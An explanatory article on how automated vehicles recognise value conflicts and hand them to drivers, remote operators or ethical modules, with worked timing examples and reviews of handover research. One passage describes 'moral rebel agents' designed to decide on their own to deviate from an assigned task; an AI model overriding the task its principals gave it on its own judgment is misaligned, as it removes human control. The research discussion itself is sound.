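# How automated vehicles hand value conflicts to drivers, remote operators and other authorities

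## What is a value conflict, and why would a vehicle pass it to someone else?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while engaged, including steering, braking, accelerating, and detecting and responding to whatever is on the road. Usually it can follow the traffic rules, avoid endangering anyone and bring its passenger to the destination on time. Sometimes, though, every option open to the vehicle sacrifices something it should protect, which researchers call a value conflict. One response is to have the vehicle pass the decision to a driver in the car, an operator in a distant control room, or a separate software component built for ethical choices (an ethical module).

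Automated vehicles already hand driving over to people for technical reasons, and the proposals for value conflicts reuse that practice's terms and many of its mechanisms. Most knowledge about handovers also comes from these technical handovers and from the remote support of robotaxis, with very little from value conflicts.

### Who acts when the system cannot continue

The usual vocabulary comes from a standard by the engineering association SAE International, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (a system that can drive wherever a typically skilled person could). Levels 2, 3 and 4 differ in who must act when the automation reaches its limits.

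At level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road, supervises the system and corrects it immediately when needed. The driver never stops driving, so there is no handover in the strict sense. According to an official text on level 2 systems in EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, only an automated driving system (ADS), which means level 3 or higher, may let the driver disengage from the driving task.

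At level 3 the ADS does all the driving, and the person in the driver's seat need not supervise it. That person must still be able to notice and obey a takeover request, the vehicle's signal that someone in it must resume driving. (SAE International calls this a "request to intervene", and some laws call it a "transition demand".) The ADS keeps driving for at least several seconds after the signal. At level 4 the occupant is a passenger, who may be asleep, and if the trip cannot continue, the ADS stops the car safely by itself. A level 4 car may still prompt the passenger to drive, for instance when the motorway ends, but safety does not depend on the passenger responding.

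Systems at these levels work only within an operational design domain (ODD), the road, weather, speed and other conditions their makers designed them for. One ODD might be slow motorway traffic in fair weather. A car can stay within its ODD through a brief change in conditions. SAE International describes a level 3 motorway system that needs visible lane lines. Over a short stretch of faded paint, it steers by its digital map and the vehicle ahead. When the lines disappear for longer, it issues a takeover request.

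The safe stop is called a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle may stop in its lane or pull over first. The first global rules for automated driving use the term "mitigated risk condition" instead. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that a UN forum had approved the rules. Under draft guidance on them, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle is expected to come to a full stop with the parking brake on. It could stop in the lane, on the shoulder, at a spot beyond the next highway exit or in the nearest parking space. The new UN Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. Under a notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting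 parties object within six months.

A robotaxi may have nobody on board who can drive, so help has to come remotely. In remote assistance, a person gives the automated driving system (ADS) information or advice, and the ADS keeps driving. In one of SAE International's two examples, a car meets unannounced roadworks and a human sends it a new path around them. In the other, a car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over, until a human looks through its cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time and can overrule the ADS. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2023) likewise describes assistance as guidance without direct control. A British working paper of October 2026, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, makes the same distinction and raises the possibility of new requirements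 for what an ADS does when the remote support it expects doesn't arrive.

### A blocked lane and a solid line

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) on a two-lane road when its sensors detect a van blocking its lane 200 metres ahead. The car can pass only by crossing a solid centre line. The oncoming lane is clear as far as the sensors reach, the passenger has an appointment, and traffic is approaching from behind.

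If the car crosses the line to pass the van, it breaks a traffic rule and risks meeting an oncoming vehicle. If it stops behind the van, it keeps the rule, but the passenger will be late and the traffic behind has to stop too. This is a value conflict, which *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) defines as a situation in which "all available options compromise some relevant values". These values may be moral, legal, social or related to safety.

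The definition rests on a formal model that describes an agent by its possible actions, its ranked goals and its beliefs, which may be false. The agent is in conflict when, given those beliefs, none of its available strategies is clearly better than the others at satisfying its goals. To include values, Rakow and colleagues add an imaginary second agent, E, whose goals are the vehicle's moral and social obligations. A value conflict is then a clash between the vehicle's goals and E's. Because E cannot stop the vehicle, the vehicle can always ignore E, and Rakow and colleagues leave open how often it may do so before it counts as misaligned. As a stopgap, they suggest explicit quotas, for example that environmental concerns should outrank efficiency for more than half of the distance travelled.

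A value conflict differs from a technical limit. In one of SAE International's cases, a radar sensor fails in a level 3 car, which can then no longer reliably detect objects in its path. The car slows down and issues a takeover request so that the driver can do what it can't. In the van example, nothing has failed. The car is inside its ODD, has detected the obstacle, and could compute and follow a smooth path around it. A better radar would detect more of the oncoming lane, but someone would still have to decide whether an empty lane is a good enough reason to cross the line.

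The standard triggers for a handover are technical problems. SAE International ties the fallback, the response when normal automated driving cannot continue, to a system failure or to leaving the ODD. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, gives as examples mechanical breakdown, ADS failure, leaving the ODD and a driver who does not respond. Neither list includes a conflict between a traffic rule and a passenger's deadline.

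In practice the boundary is less clear. Remote assistance covers any situation that the ADS "cannot manage", which includes more than faults. If the new path around the roadworks crosses a solid line, the remote assistant has settled a value conflict, perhaps without noticing. Some apparent conflicts also turn out not to exist once more information is available. If the van is about to drive off, the car can follow the rule and still make the appointment.

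### Everyday conflicts and life-and-death dilemmas

Rakow and colleagues hold that trade-offs between values are common in everyday traffic. In one of their examples, a car passes a cyclist at a legal distance that the cyclist still finds intimidating because of the noise or splashing water. In another, a truck driver who is being overtaken slows down to help the traffic flow, although no rule requires it and the delivery has a deadline. They consider dilemmas like the trolley problem rare, though public argument about the ethics of automated cars has often centred on this thought experiment about whom to sacrifice when somebody must die.

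In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) showed 18 specialists a video of such a scene, in which an automated car catches up with a cyclist riding at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid overtaking, the opposite lane is empty, and the passenger will miss an important meeting if the car slows down. The specialists consistently put safety first. They were more flexible about the traffic rules, depending on the context, and they weighed efficiency and comfort against the other considerations. In answer to a more general question, one specialist said that a car that put zero risk above everything else might never move.

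Neither work measures how often such conflicts occur. Suryana and colleagues recruited their eighteen interviewees through their own professional networks and referrals, and twelve were academics. The interviews are good evidence that people who know the field see real ethical questions in ordinary overtaking. The main support for the claim that such questions are common is that the scenes are very familiar to regular drivers, all of whom have come across a badly parked van.

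An emergency offers a useful contrast with the van. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025), a plain-language account by Rakow and colleagues, imagines a dog running into a quiet suburban road. The car can swerve towards an oncoming automated car that might make room, steer into the roadside barrier, or continue straight and injure the dog. According to the account, only the last option harms a living creature, while the other two risk material damage. That seems to understate the danger of swerving into oncoming traffic. How much the dog should count is also unsettled. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records that in May 2026 experts working on the UN rules discussed a proposal to include animals among "other road users". One worry was whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects, and the experts postponed the matter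 to a later meeting.

If the dog appears 15 metres ahead, a car travelling at 20 metres per second reaches it in three quarters of a second, or in a second and a half at half the speed. The van is ten seconds away at 20 metres per second, and the car can gain more time by braking. The car therefore has a realistic chance to consult someone only about the van, even though both situations are value conflicts and the dog arguably presents the graver choice.

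### Settling, delegating and transferring

Rakow and colleagues distinguish three things that tend to be grouped together as "handing over". Resolution is choosing or carrying out an action that settles the conflict. Delegation is assigning responsibility for settling it to an outside authority. Transfer is the operational handover that carries out the delegation.

The car facing the van resolves the conflict itself if its designers have allowed it to weigh the rule against the delay and it acts on its own decision. If they have not, its instructions may name a remote operator as the authority for such cases. Naming that authority is delegation, which the designers can do long before the car meets the van. The transfer happens on the road, when the car contacts the operator, presents the problem and waits for an answer. Even when the delegation is clear, the transfer can fail because the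 connection drops or nobody answers.

How much the vehicle hands over also depends on the recipient. A driver who answers a takeover request takes over the driving as well as the decision. A remote assistant may be asked only for a decision, such as whether the car may cross the line, which the ADS then carries out. Advice alone would be of little use after a radar failure, because the ADS could no longer drive safely.

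In 2025, Rakow and colleagues combined these steps with an extended ODD that ranks the goals a vehicle may sacrifice, an explanation for the recipient, an estimate of how long an answer can take and a prepared manoeuvre in case no answer arrives. The full scheme is a design proposal, and they report no trial of it in a vehicle. Its conflict model comes from 2019 work by Damm and colleagues, which formalises the "conflict triangle" of goals, beliefs and behaviour that the peace researcher Johan Galtung described in 1969. The idea of confining a machine's moral discretion to certain contexts had already appeared in preliminary form as "Moral ODDs". For cases where every choice is in some way unethical, Rakow and colleagues draw on 2016 work by Dennis and colleagues, in which a machine has to identify and justify the least unethical choice.

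### Reasons for and against passing a conflict on

One reason to pass a conflict on is that the manufacturer may lack the authority to settle it. A driver who crosses a solid line to get round a van decides only for that occasion, while a manufacturer that programs cars to do so decides for every car it sells. Suryana and colleagues consider this systematic encoding a basic ethical difficulty of automated driving. Rakow and colleagues cite the German Ethics Commission, which produced an ethics code for automated driving in 2017, for the view that vehicles may not be allowed to settle some socially contested situations by themselves.

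A vehicle may also pass a value conflict to someone else because it lacks relevant knowledge. AIhub's account notes that arriving on time may matter more than saving fuel on the way to an important meeting, and less on a leisure trip. The passenger can easily tell the vehicle how much an appointment matters, which no camera can detect.

A third reason to hand the decision to a person is accountability. Suryana and colleagues trace the worry about a "responsibility gap" to the debate over automated weapons, where critics feared that a machine might do wrong and leave no person properly answerable. If an identifiable person decides whether the car crosses the line, that person can at least give reasons for the choice. Whether the law should also hold them liable is a separate question.

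A drawback of passing the conflict to someone else is delay. It takes time to send a question, understand it and answer it, and the car has to do something in the meantime. If it slows or stops, it holds up the traffic behind, which is one of the harms it was weighing. According to AIhub's account, a vehicle that stops overcautiously at every uncertainty could itself become a hazard, and one of the experts Suryana and colleagues interviewed warned that needless stops disrupt traffic flow and frustrate other drivers.

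The recipient may also have less information than the vehicle. At level 3, the person in the driver's seat is free to look away from the road, so they may know exactly how urgent the appointment is but not what is coming the other way. In the same interviews, one expert said that a system should not depend on a continuously alert driver, and another wanted fallbacks that work when the user's attention lapses. They were talking about safety in general, but inattention matters for value conflicts too, because a person who has just looked up from a phone is poorly prepared to weigh a traffic rule. A remote operator depends on what the car's cameras show. That was enough to recognise an empty bag, but it is harder to judge whether a gap in oncoming traffic will last long enough to get past a van, and the car's own sensors may be better suited to that.

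## How does the vehicle recognise that a conflict is not its own to settle?

Before a car can pass on a value conflict, it has to detect the conflict and determine whether it may settle it alone. Rakow and colleagues propose using a formal model of conflict for detection and an extended operational design domain to define what the car may settle. Computer scientists in Oldenburg originally built the model for conflicts between two vehicles.

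### Conflicts between two cars

*Dynamic Conflict Resolution Using Justification Based Reasoning* (Damm, Fränzle and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a car, A, on a two-lane motorway with an obstacle in its lane. A second car, B, is approaching from behind in the left lane.

Each car has a set of goals Φ, such as avoiding a collision, changing lane and driving fast. A weight function w: 2^Φ → ℕ gives a whole number to every combination of goals, where 2^Φ is the set of all combinations. A car that cannot meet all its goals can compare the weight of "no collision and a quick lane change" with that of "no collision and high speed". Damm and colleagues note that the weights will have to reflect morals and law, but do not derive them.

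A's knowledge of the road comes from its sensors, whose readings may contradict each other. Suppose the radar indicates that B is fast and the lidar (a laser scanner) indicates that B is slow. The model sorts the evidence into consistent sets, each describing worlds that A must consider possible. B is fast in some of these worlds and slow in the others.

A strategy determines what A does next, given everything it has observed so far. A winning strategy achieves A's goals in every world that A considers possible. If A's only goals are to drive slowly, comfortably and without a collision, it can stay in its lane until B has passed. That works at either speed, so A has a winning strategy despite the disagreement between the sensors. But suppose A's goal is to get round the obstacle, pulling out behind B if B is fast and ahead of B if B is slow. Each plan then works in only some of the possible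 worlds, so A has no winning strategy.

The formal definition of a "believed possible conflict" also takes B's interests into account. A starts with the most valuable combinations of goals that it could achieve in all its possible worlds if B helped. Each combination has a joint plan (a, b′), where a is A's own moves and b′ is the moves A would like B to make. A then replaces b′ with b, a strategy that B might follow to achieve its own most valuable goals. A believes it is in a possible conflict with B if, for each of A's plans, there is some possible world and some b for which (a, b) fails to satisfy both cars' goals. In other words, A could get what it wants with B's help but has no plan that works whatever B reasonably does for itself.

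In this definition, B is self-interested but not hostile. *Justification Based Reasoning in Dynamic Conflict Resolution* (Damm, Fränzle and colleagues, 2019), a preprint of the same work, adds that A has beliefs about how much each goal matters to B, and that A must plan for the worst from everything else on the road.

### Four steps towards a resolution

Once A has found a conflict, it works through four steps. Each demands more cooperation than the last and leaves the cars less privacy.

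The cars first share observations. B reports that it is fast, and A gives this report more weight than its own sensors and rules out every possible world in which B is slow. Pulling out behind B is now a winning strategy. If B is still far enough away that it might brake, the cars then share strategies. A requests B's plan, and B reports that it will not slow down. If B does not share its plans, the cars can share goals. A requests that B respect A's preference that B keep its speed, and B adopts that goal.

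Sometimes the goals are incompatible even with full information, so in the last step the cars agree which goals to sacrifice. They keep the highest-weighted combination of goals for which a joint winning strategy exists. In the example, both cars avoid a collision, and B stays fast because it is already in the fast lane. A gives up its immediate lane change and its speed.

Damm and colleagues wrote a program that performs this search. It tests A's strategies one by one, records which pieces of evidence explain each failure, uses that evidence to work out what information is missing, and starts again with that information. If the fourth step also fails, the program stops without a resolution. The cars would then need an outside arbiter, so this is a natural point to pass the conflict on.

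The prototype uses Yices, a tool that checks whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once. Damm and colleagues tried it on variations of what they call a toy example, a two-lane road on which two cars hop from position to position. A's picture of the road does not change while the program runs, although a car closing on a van at 20 metres per second would keep moving during that time. Damm and colleagues leave time limits to future work.

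### Actual and believed conflicts

The model records the actual situation separately from each car's beliefs about it. A car can therefore miss a real conflict or detect one that does not exist.

In a conflict that is merely believed, a solution exists but the car lacks the information to find it. Suppose the road authority has repainted the centre line beside the van as a broken line, but the car's map still shows a solid one. The car would detect a conflict between the rule and the appointment, and might call a remote operator when a closer look at the paint would settle the matter. Better information resolves this kind of conflict, and the first three steps supply it.

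The opposite error is harder to correct. Rakow and colleagues describe a car with two goals, a short travel time and no discomfort for cyclists. It overtakes a cyclist closely and causes discomfort, but cannot detect this. It therefore registers both goals as satisfied and has no conflict to pass on. Designers could add sensors that pick up signs of discomfort, which would let the car recognise the conflict. They could also forbid close overtaking or relax the travel-time goal, which would prevent the conflict without the car having to detect it.

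### Values as the goals of an imagined agent

To apply the model to values, Rakow and colleagues replace B with E, the imagined agent that stands for the car's moral and social obligations. Designers first express a value as a goal with a priority, for example that cyclists should feel safe. They then turn the goal into rules and limits for the planning software, such as a wider passing distance on a wet road.

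At the blocked lane, the car's own goal is to arrive on time. E's goals include keeping to the right of the solid line and not endangering oncoming traffic. They probably also include not holding up the traffic behind, in which case they conflict with one another even without the passenger's appointment.

E is an odd substitute for B. The 2019 definition depends on what B might do, because B can get in A's way. E cannot, and it has no radar readings to share or plans to reveal. Further observations may still help, for instance if the van's driver returns and starts the engine. But once the car has the facts, only the last step remains, which is choosing the goal to sacrifice, and there is nobody to negotiate with. Unless someone has ranked the goals in advance, someone has to decide on the spot.

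### The value-aligned operational design domain

The value-aligned operational design domain (VODD) provides for both. Its forerunner is the "moral operational domain", which Rakow and Schwammberger (2023) proposed in *Brake or Drive* to define the moral decisions a vehicle may or must take in a given situation. Their vehicle sorts its options into rough classes, such as "morally very good" or "slightly bad", and attaches a confidence value to each classification. Confidence can be low because a sensor reading is poor or because people disagree morally, as they do on whether one may steal for the poor. If confidence is too low, "moral control" returns to a human stakeholder. Rakow and Schwammberger expected many conflicts to fall in the grey area of the scale, and noted that some emergencies, such as a sudden flood on the road, may leave no time for a transfer.

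A VODD has two parts, a scope of autonomy and a domain. The scope of autonomy is a ranking of goals that the vehicle may sacrifice by itself. When goals share a rank, the vehicle chooses between them according to the situation, and user feedback may later refine the order. The domain consists of entry, invariant and exit conditions. Entry conditions must hold before the vehicle starts to use the VODD, and invariant conditions must hold while it does. Exit conditions end its use and specify who or what takes over, which may be a driver, a remote operator, an ethical module or another VODD. Each condition has a confidence level that the vehicle must reach before acting on it.

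In Rakow and colleagues' motorway example, low emissions, short travel time and smooth traffic share a rank, so the car may trade them off freely. The car can enter the VODD only if it has no plan to leave the motorway within 60 seconds. While the VODD applies, the car must be on the motorway in normal traffic, be heading for its destination, and have no plan to leave the motorway within 30 seconds. The longer limit for entry presumably stops the car from leaving the VODD immediately after entering it.

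The car involves the driver under two conditions. The driver has said that the trip may take up to 20% longer than necessary, and if the car predicts with 85% confidence that it will exceed this limit, it asks for the driver's input. If it predicts with 70% confidence that it must leave the motorway within 30 seconds, it transfers control. The second condition has little to do with values and resembles the edge of an ordinary operational design domain (ODD).

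Suppose the trip normally takes 50 minutes, so the driver accepts up to 60. The car stays behind a slow lorry to save fuel and forecasts 57 minutes, which is within its scope. Then a queue forms ahead and the forecast rises to 62. If the forecast errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 minutes, the chance of exceeding 60 minutes is about 69%, but the car does not ask the driver until the forecast reaches about 64 minutes, a delay of 28%. With a 70% threshold, it would ask at about 62 minutes. The required confidence therefore raises the limit the driver thought they had set, and raises it further when the forecast is less certain. Rakow and colleagues do not derive their percentages, which are only illustrative.

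### A VODD for the blocked lane

Rakow and colleagues do not write a VODD for a van blocking a lane. One could look like this, with invented figures:

| Part | Content | Confidence | Who decides next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The car may sacrifice comfort first, then the flow of traffic behind it, then up to five minutes of the passenger's time. | – | The car |
| Entry | A stationary vehicle blocks the lane, and every way past it crosses a solid line. | 90% | The car |
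| Invariant | The car can stop behind the obstacle without hard braking, or has already stopped. | 95% | The car |
| Exit | The lane clears. | 90% | The car, under the VODD for ordinary driving |
| Exit | A police officer directs the car past the obstacle. | 90% | The officer |
| Exit | Waiting will cost the passenger more than five minutes. | 80% | A remote operator |

At 200 metres the car might estimate a 60% chance of a long wait, since the van could be about to turn off. It slows down, which its scope allows. Closer up, it detects hazard lights and an open rear door, and the estimate rises above 80%. The car then asks the remote operator for permission to cross the line, with more certainty than it had at 200 metres but less time to get an answer.

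The scope does not include the solid line, so the car may never cross it on its own authority. Designers could reasonably disagree with this restriction. A chapter in the 2015 collection *Autonomes Fahren* discusses whether rules such as "do not cross double yellow lines" are fixed constraints at all, given that human drivers often treat them as guidelines. Google's early self-driving cars had trouble at four-way stops because they waited for other cars to stop fully, while human drivers often rolled through. Rakow and Schwammberger cite work on the British Highway Code that separates "must" rules from "should" rules. A "must" takes priority over a "should", and a vehicle may choose between two "shoulds", but the work does not resolve conflicts between two "musts". In some cases the law already ranks the rules. A driver has to obey a police officer even if that means breaking another rule,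 which is why the officer has a row in the table.

If the designers added crossing the solid line to the scope, the car could pass the van without consulting anyone. So people decide which conflicts belong to someone else when they write the VODD, and the car only has to recognise that its situation matches one of the conditions.

### Other ways to trigger a handover

Another approach is to compute a moral score and act when it crosses a threshold. Narayanan (2019), in *When is it right and good for an intelligent autonomous vehicle to take over ...*, applies this to a handover in the opposite direction, where a human is driving and the car must decide when it may take control and when it should return it.

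Narayanan uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. A speed of 60 miles per hour, for instance, is "high risk" to a degree of 0.5 and "low risk" to the same degree. One component assesses whether taking control is right as a matter of duty, and another whether it is good, considering the effect on the driver's autonomy. Both give a result for taking control if the distance to the next vehicle, the position in the lane and the speed are all high-risk, and against it if all three are low-risk. A third component combines the two results into a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more justifies taking control, a score below 5 does not, and a score in between is a "grey state". Of 308 samples from a simulation, 61 justified taking control, 227 did not, and 20 were grey.

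The grey state probably reflects a gap in the rules rather than a clash of duties, although either may be a good reason to consult someone. In the rule that a learning algorithm extracted for this state, both components score exactly 5.5, the midpoint of the scale, probably because the sensor readings were mixed and none of the rules applied. In a cross-validation test, one of the learning methods Narayanan tried, a small neural network, classified every clear case correctly but only 5 of the 20 grey ones, though longer training corrected most of the errors. Narayanan chose the parameters for demonstration and ran everything in simulation.

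Some agents are designed to decide for themselves, without consulting anyone, whether to deviate from an assigned task that may clash with a moral obligation. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila and Aha, 2026) formalises five such kinds of agent, ranging from an "amoral" agent that pursues the task regardless to a "dutiful" one that combines moral rules, a weighing of outcomes and a commitment to the task.

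In a larger body of work, a system hands over when it is likely to be wrong. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) describes "learning to defer", in which a deferral function assigns each case to the most suitable expert, accounting for that expert's cost in that case. Roughly, the system passes a case on if its own expected error is greater than the expert's expected error plus the cost of asking. The method suits questions with a known correct answer, such as whether an object is a van. But whether the car should have crossed the line depends on whose ranking of values one applies, so it is unclear what would count as an error.

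*SafePath* (Doula, Mühlhäuser and Sanchez Guinea, 2025) applies uncertainty-based deferral to driving. One language model proposes several paths, and a second picks the best in a multiple-choice question. The lower the probability the second model gives a path, the higher that path's score. Doula and colleagues set a cut-off for acceptable scores using conformal prediction, a statistical method that draws on past cases. With 5,000 past cases and a permitted error rate of 10%, the cut-off is the 4,501st lowest score. The system keeps every path that scores at or below it. If the past cases resemble the new one, there is at least a 90% probability that at least one of the remaining paths is safe.

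If one path remains, the car takes it. If several remain and they are similar enough, the car takes the one with the lowest expected collision risk. If they differ too much, or if none remains, a human takes over.

Facing the van, such a system might keep both "stop" and "go round" and rightly call a human because the two paths differ. But Doula and colleagues count a path as safe only if it obeys all traffic laws. If the second model is confident about stopping, only one path remains and the car stops without calling a human, however much the passenger loses by it. The trigger depends on uncertainty about which path is best, and a value conflict can exist without that uncertainty.

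*AURA* (2026), a system for urban navigation in which a human and the software share control, uses more concrete triggers. It flags a takeover if more than 10% of the planned path overlaps with areas the vehicle cannot cross, such as walls, or if the path departs from the human's instructions. Neither trigger would respond to the conflict over the solid line, because the vehicle can physically cross the line and the way round the van leads to the passenger's destination.

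### Missed and needless transfers

All these methods can miss a conflict while reporting high confidence. *SUPER-AD* (2025) describes driving software whose planner cannot recognise that its picture of the scene is uncertain and is then misled by overconfident predictions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which covers decision aids in general, notes that a model may be "confidently incorrect", so its stated uncertainty cannot reveal every failure.

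Value conflicts are harder to recognise, because a vehicle cannot flag a conflict with a value it does not represent. If E's goals do not include keeping cyclists dry, the car will splash a cyclist without detecting a conflict. Changing the confidence threshold would not help, because the car has no estimate to compare with it.

Even for the values a car does represent, its designers have to choose a threshold for calling someone. Suppose one blocked lane in a hundred involves a conflict beyond the car's scope. In a thousand blocked lanes, a sensitive detector that catches 90% of these conflicts and wrongly flags 5% of the other cases would send the recipient 9 justified calls and about 50 needless ones. A stricter detector that catches half of the conflicts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other cases would send 5 justified calls and about 5 needless ones, but it would miss the other 5 conflicts.

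The figures above are invented, but Doula and colleagues measured how sharply handovers in a real system change with its threshold. When they raised the similarity they required between paths from 0.85 to 0.95, the share of decisions handed to a human rose from 0% to 35%. KnowNo, an older method used for comparison, handed every decision to a human. Doula and colleagues ran their remaining experiments at 0.85, with no handovers, so the low collision rates they found give no evidence on whether calling a human helps.

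Data from ordinary roads suggest that a good balance may be hard to find. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BATON*, recorded drivers using level 2 systems and tested whether software could predict when they would take back control. The resulting benchmark contains 1,793 takeovers in 162 hours of driving, and drivers initiated 92.5% of them. At one false alarm per hour, the best model caught 28% of takeovers, mostly by detecting that the driver had begun to brake or steer. When the models had no pedal or steering data, and only data from at least a second before the driver acted, none caught more than 2%. Predicting takeovers is a different task from recognising value conflicts, but if cameras and vehicle data give so little warning of a takeover, they may also reveal little about why a situation troubles the people in it.

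A late alarm can be nearly as bad as none. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) describes a training method in which an expert takes over from a driving model when the software predicts a collision. Delaying the takeover by 0.3 seconds raised the rate of collisions with the road user who had triggered the alarm from 11.1% to 28.0%. These are last-moment emergencies, and the car has far more time in the van example, but it uses up that time too if it waits until it is nearly certain.

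A company that employs remote operators pays for every needless call, but it finds out about a missed conflict only if somebody complains. That gives the company a reason to raise the threshold for calling an operator, wherever the right balance lies.

### Finding the missing values

Rakow and colleagues propose two answers to the problem of unrepresented values. One is to look for these values during design. Developers start from cautious assumptions about what people care about and build a simple model of a typical encounter, including each party's goals, beliefs and actions. They then search the model for conflicts, either by simulation or by working systematically through the states it can reach. They show the resulting scenes to the people concerned, revise the model and repeat the search.

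In the cyclist example, the developers would at first give the car only a weak commitment to other people's comfort. The search would then find many lawful but unpleasant overtakes. The developers could show cyclists these overtakes in different lighting and on different road surfaces, and learn that splashing water and noise matter as well as distance.

The result depends on whom the developers ask. The AlphaGalileo press release *A New Test Can Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions* describes a study in which 274 people with advanced degrees in philosophy judged the morality of drivers' decisions in a set of scenarios, so researchers can collect such judgements in fair numbers. But cyclists are more likely than philosophers to mention the splashing, even if philosophers may disagree in instructive ways about duties and consequences.

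The other answer is to learn from complaints once the vehicles are on the road. Each vehicle logs its surroundings, people report behaviour that bothers them, and developers compare the reports with the logs. If the vehicle recorded only distance and speed, developers may be unable to explain a cyclist's complaint until they add the state of the road to the log. The conflict model helps them choose what to record because it identifies the goals, beliefs and actions that contributed to a conflict.

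Both answers are untested proposals, like the rest of the scheme, and Rakow and colleagues say that developing and updating a whole network of VODDs is an open challenge. Some people will also complain more readily than others. A passenger who misses an appointment because the car waited behind the van knows which company to write to, while an oncoming driver who had to brake because the car crossed the line may have no idea who operates it.

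## How long can the vehicle wait for an answer?

A moving vehicle loses options while it waits for someone to settle a value conflict. The architecture that Rakow and colleagues propose therefore includes a component that estimates "the last feasible point for receiving a resolution" and prepares a fallback manoeuvre. They give no algorithm for the estimate, but research on collision avoidance supplies most of what one would need. Whether the vehicle should wait until that point depends on how likely an answer is and how much it would improve the outcome. Computer scientists worked on this problem two decades ago for office software.

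### The last feasible handover point

The last feasible handover point is the latest moment at which the vehicle can receive an answer and still carry it out safely. It depends on two times: the latest start of the manoeuvre the recipient may choose, and the latest start of the fallback the vehicle performs if nobody answers. The answer must arrive shortly before the earlier of the two, because the vehicle needs a moment to process it.

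Suppose the car travelling at 20 metres per second towards a van 200 metres ahead has a fallback of stopping in its lane, 5 metres short of the van. The brakes take effect half a second after the car triggers them, then slow it at 4 m/s². *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses the same rate for emergency stops, as a compromise between a comfortable stop and a short one. The car covers 10 metres before the brakes take effect and 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 metres while braking. With the 5-metre margin, it needs 65 metres, so it can drive on for 135 metres and must trigger the brakes within 6.75 seconds.

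The recipient may instead tell the car to pass the van. If the lane change takes 4 seconds, including the delay before the car starts to turn, the car travels 80 metres in that time. With the same margin, it must begin by 5.75 seconds. If permission to pass arrives at 6 seconds, it is too late at this speed, although the car can still stop. A sharper lane change of 2.5 seconds could begin as late as 7.25 seconds, but the car could wait for an answer only until 6.75 seconds, because after that it could no longer stop in time if none came.

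Collision avoidance uses a similar quantity but takes the later time. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review, defines the time-to-manoeuvre as the latest moment at which a manoeuvre, such as braking or steering, still prevents a collision. The time-to-react is the maximum of these times over a set of manoeuvres, because one successful manoeuvre is enough to avoid the collision. With the original 4-second lane change, that maximum is 6.75 seconds. A car that consults someone needs the minimum, 5.75 seconds, because the recipient has a real choice only while every option is still open. The car could also withdraw an option when it expires and keep waiting for an answer about the others.

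Delays leave the recipient less of this time. Suppose the car needs half a second to check an answer and plan the manoeuvre, and each message to or from a remote operator takes a quarter of a second, though real networks vary. The answer must then reach the car by 5.25 seconds, so the operator must send it by 5 seconds. The question also takes a quarter of a second to arrive, which leaves the operator at most 4.75 seconds to understand the scene and decide. If the car first takes three seconds to become confident that the van will not move, the operator has 1.75 seconds.

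The car can gain time by slowing down. Braking gently at 2 m/s² to 10 m/s takes 5 seconds and 75 metres, which leaves 125 metres to the van. At the lower speed, the car needs only 22.5 metres to stop or 45 metres to change lane, including the margins.

| | Steady 20 m/s | Slowing to 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Latest start of passing | 5.75 s | 13 s |
| Latest start of stopping | 6.75 s | 15.25 s |
| Answer must reach the car by | 5.25 s | 12.5 s |
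| Operator must send it by | 5 s | 12.25 s |
| Operator's time to decide | 4.75 s | 12 s |

Slowing down gives the operator about two and a half times as long to answer, but delays the passenger and the traffic behind by a few seconds. If the car stops with enough room to pull out again, neither limit applies, and it can wait as long as the people affected will tolerate.

In the case of the dog in the suburban street, the car has no time to send a request. Suppose it is travelling at 14 metres per second, about 50 km/h, when the dog appears 15 metres ahead. With a delay of 0.3 seconds followed by hard braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 4.2 + 12.25 = 16.45 metres to stop. To stop in time, it would have had to start responding about a tenth of a second before the dog appeared. Braking immediately still cuts the speed at impact to just under 5 metres per second. At 13 metres per second, the car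 could just have stopped.

The car might still steer round the dog. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) examines a car and a truck at a T-junction and estimates that dodging an obstacle requires a time to collision of at least 0.5 to 1.5 seconds and enough room at the side. The dog is 1.07 seconds away, within that range, so it is unclear whether the car could dodge it.

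### When other road users can move

So far the van has stood still and the oncoming lane has been empty. A cautious planner cannot assume the lane is empty, because a car may be approaching just beyond sensor range. Suppose that range is 250 metres and both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second. Passing the van takes about 9 seconds, with 4 seconds to pull out, 1 second alongside and 4 seconds to return. The two cars together cover 360 metres in that time, so the planner cannot rule out a collision. If the automated car slows to 10 metres per second, they still cover 270 metres. If it first stops behind the van and then accelerates past at 2 m/s², it needs about 30 metres and 5.5 seconds. The hidden car covers 110 metres in that time, making a total of 140 metres, well within sensor range.

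Under this assumption, an operator who gives permission at 5 seconds authorises something the car cannot show to be safe. The 5.75-second figure is therefore valid only if the car can see, or learn from another source, that the road is clear for long enough. Otherwise, it is more useful to ask the operator whether the car may pass after stopping, and the operator has much more time to answer that.

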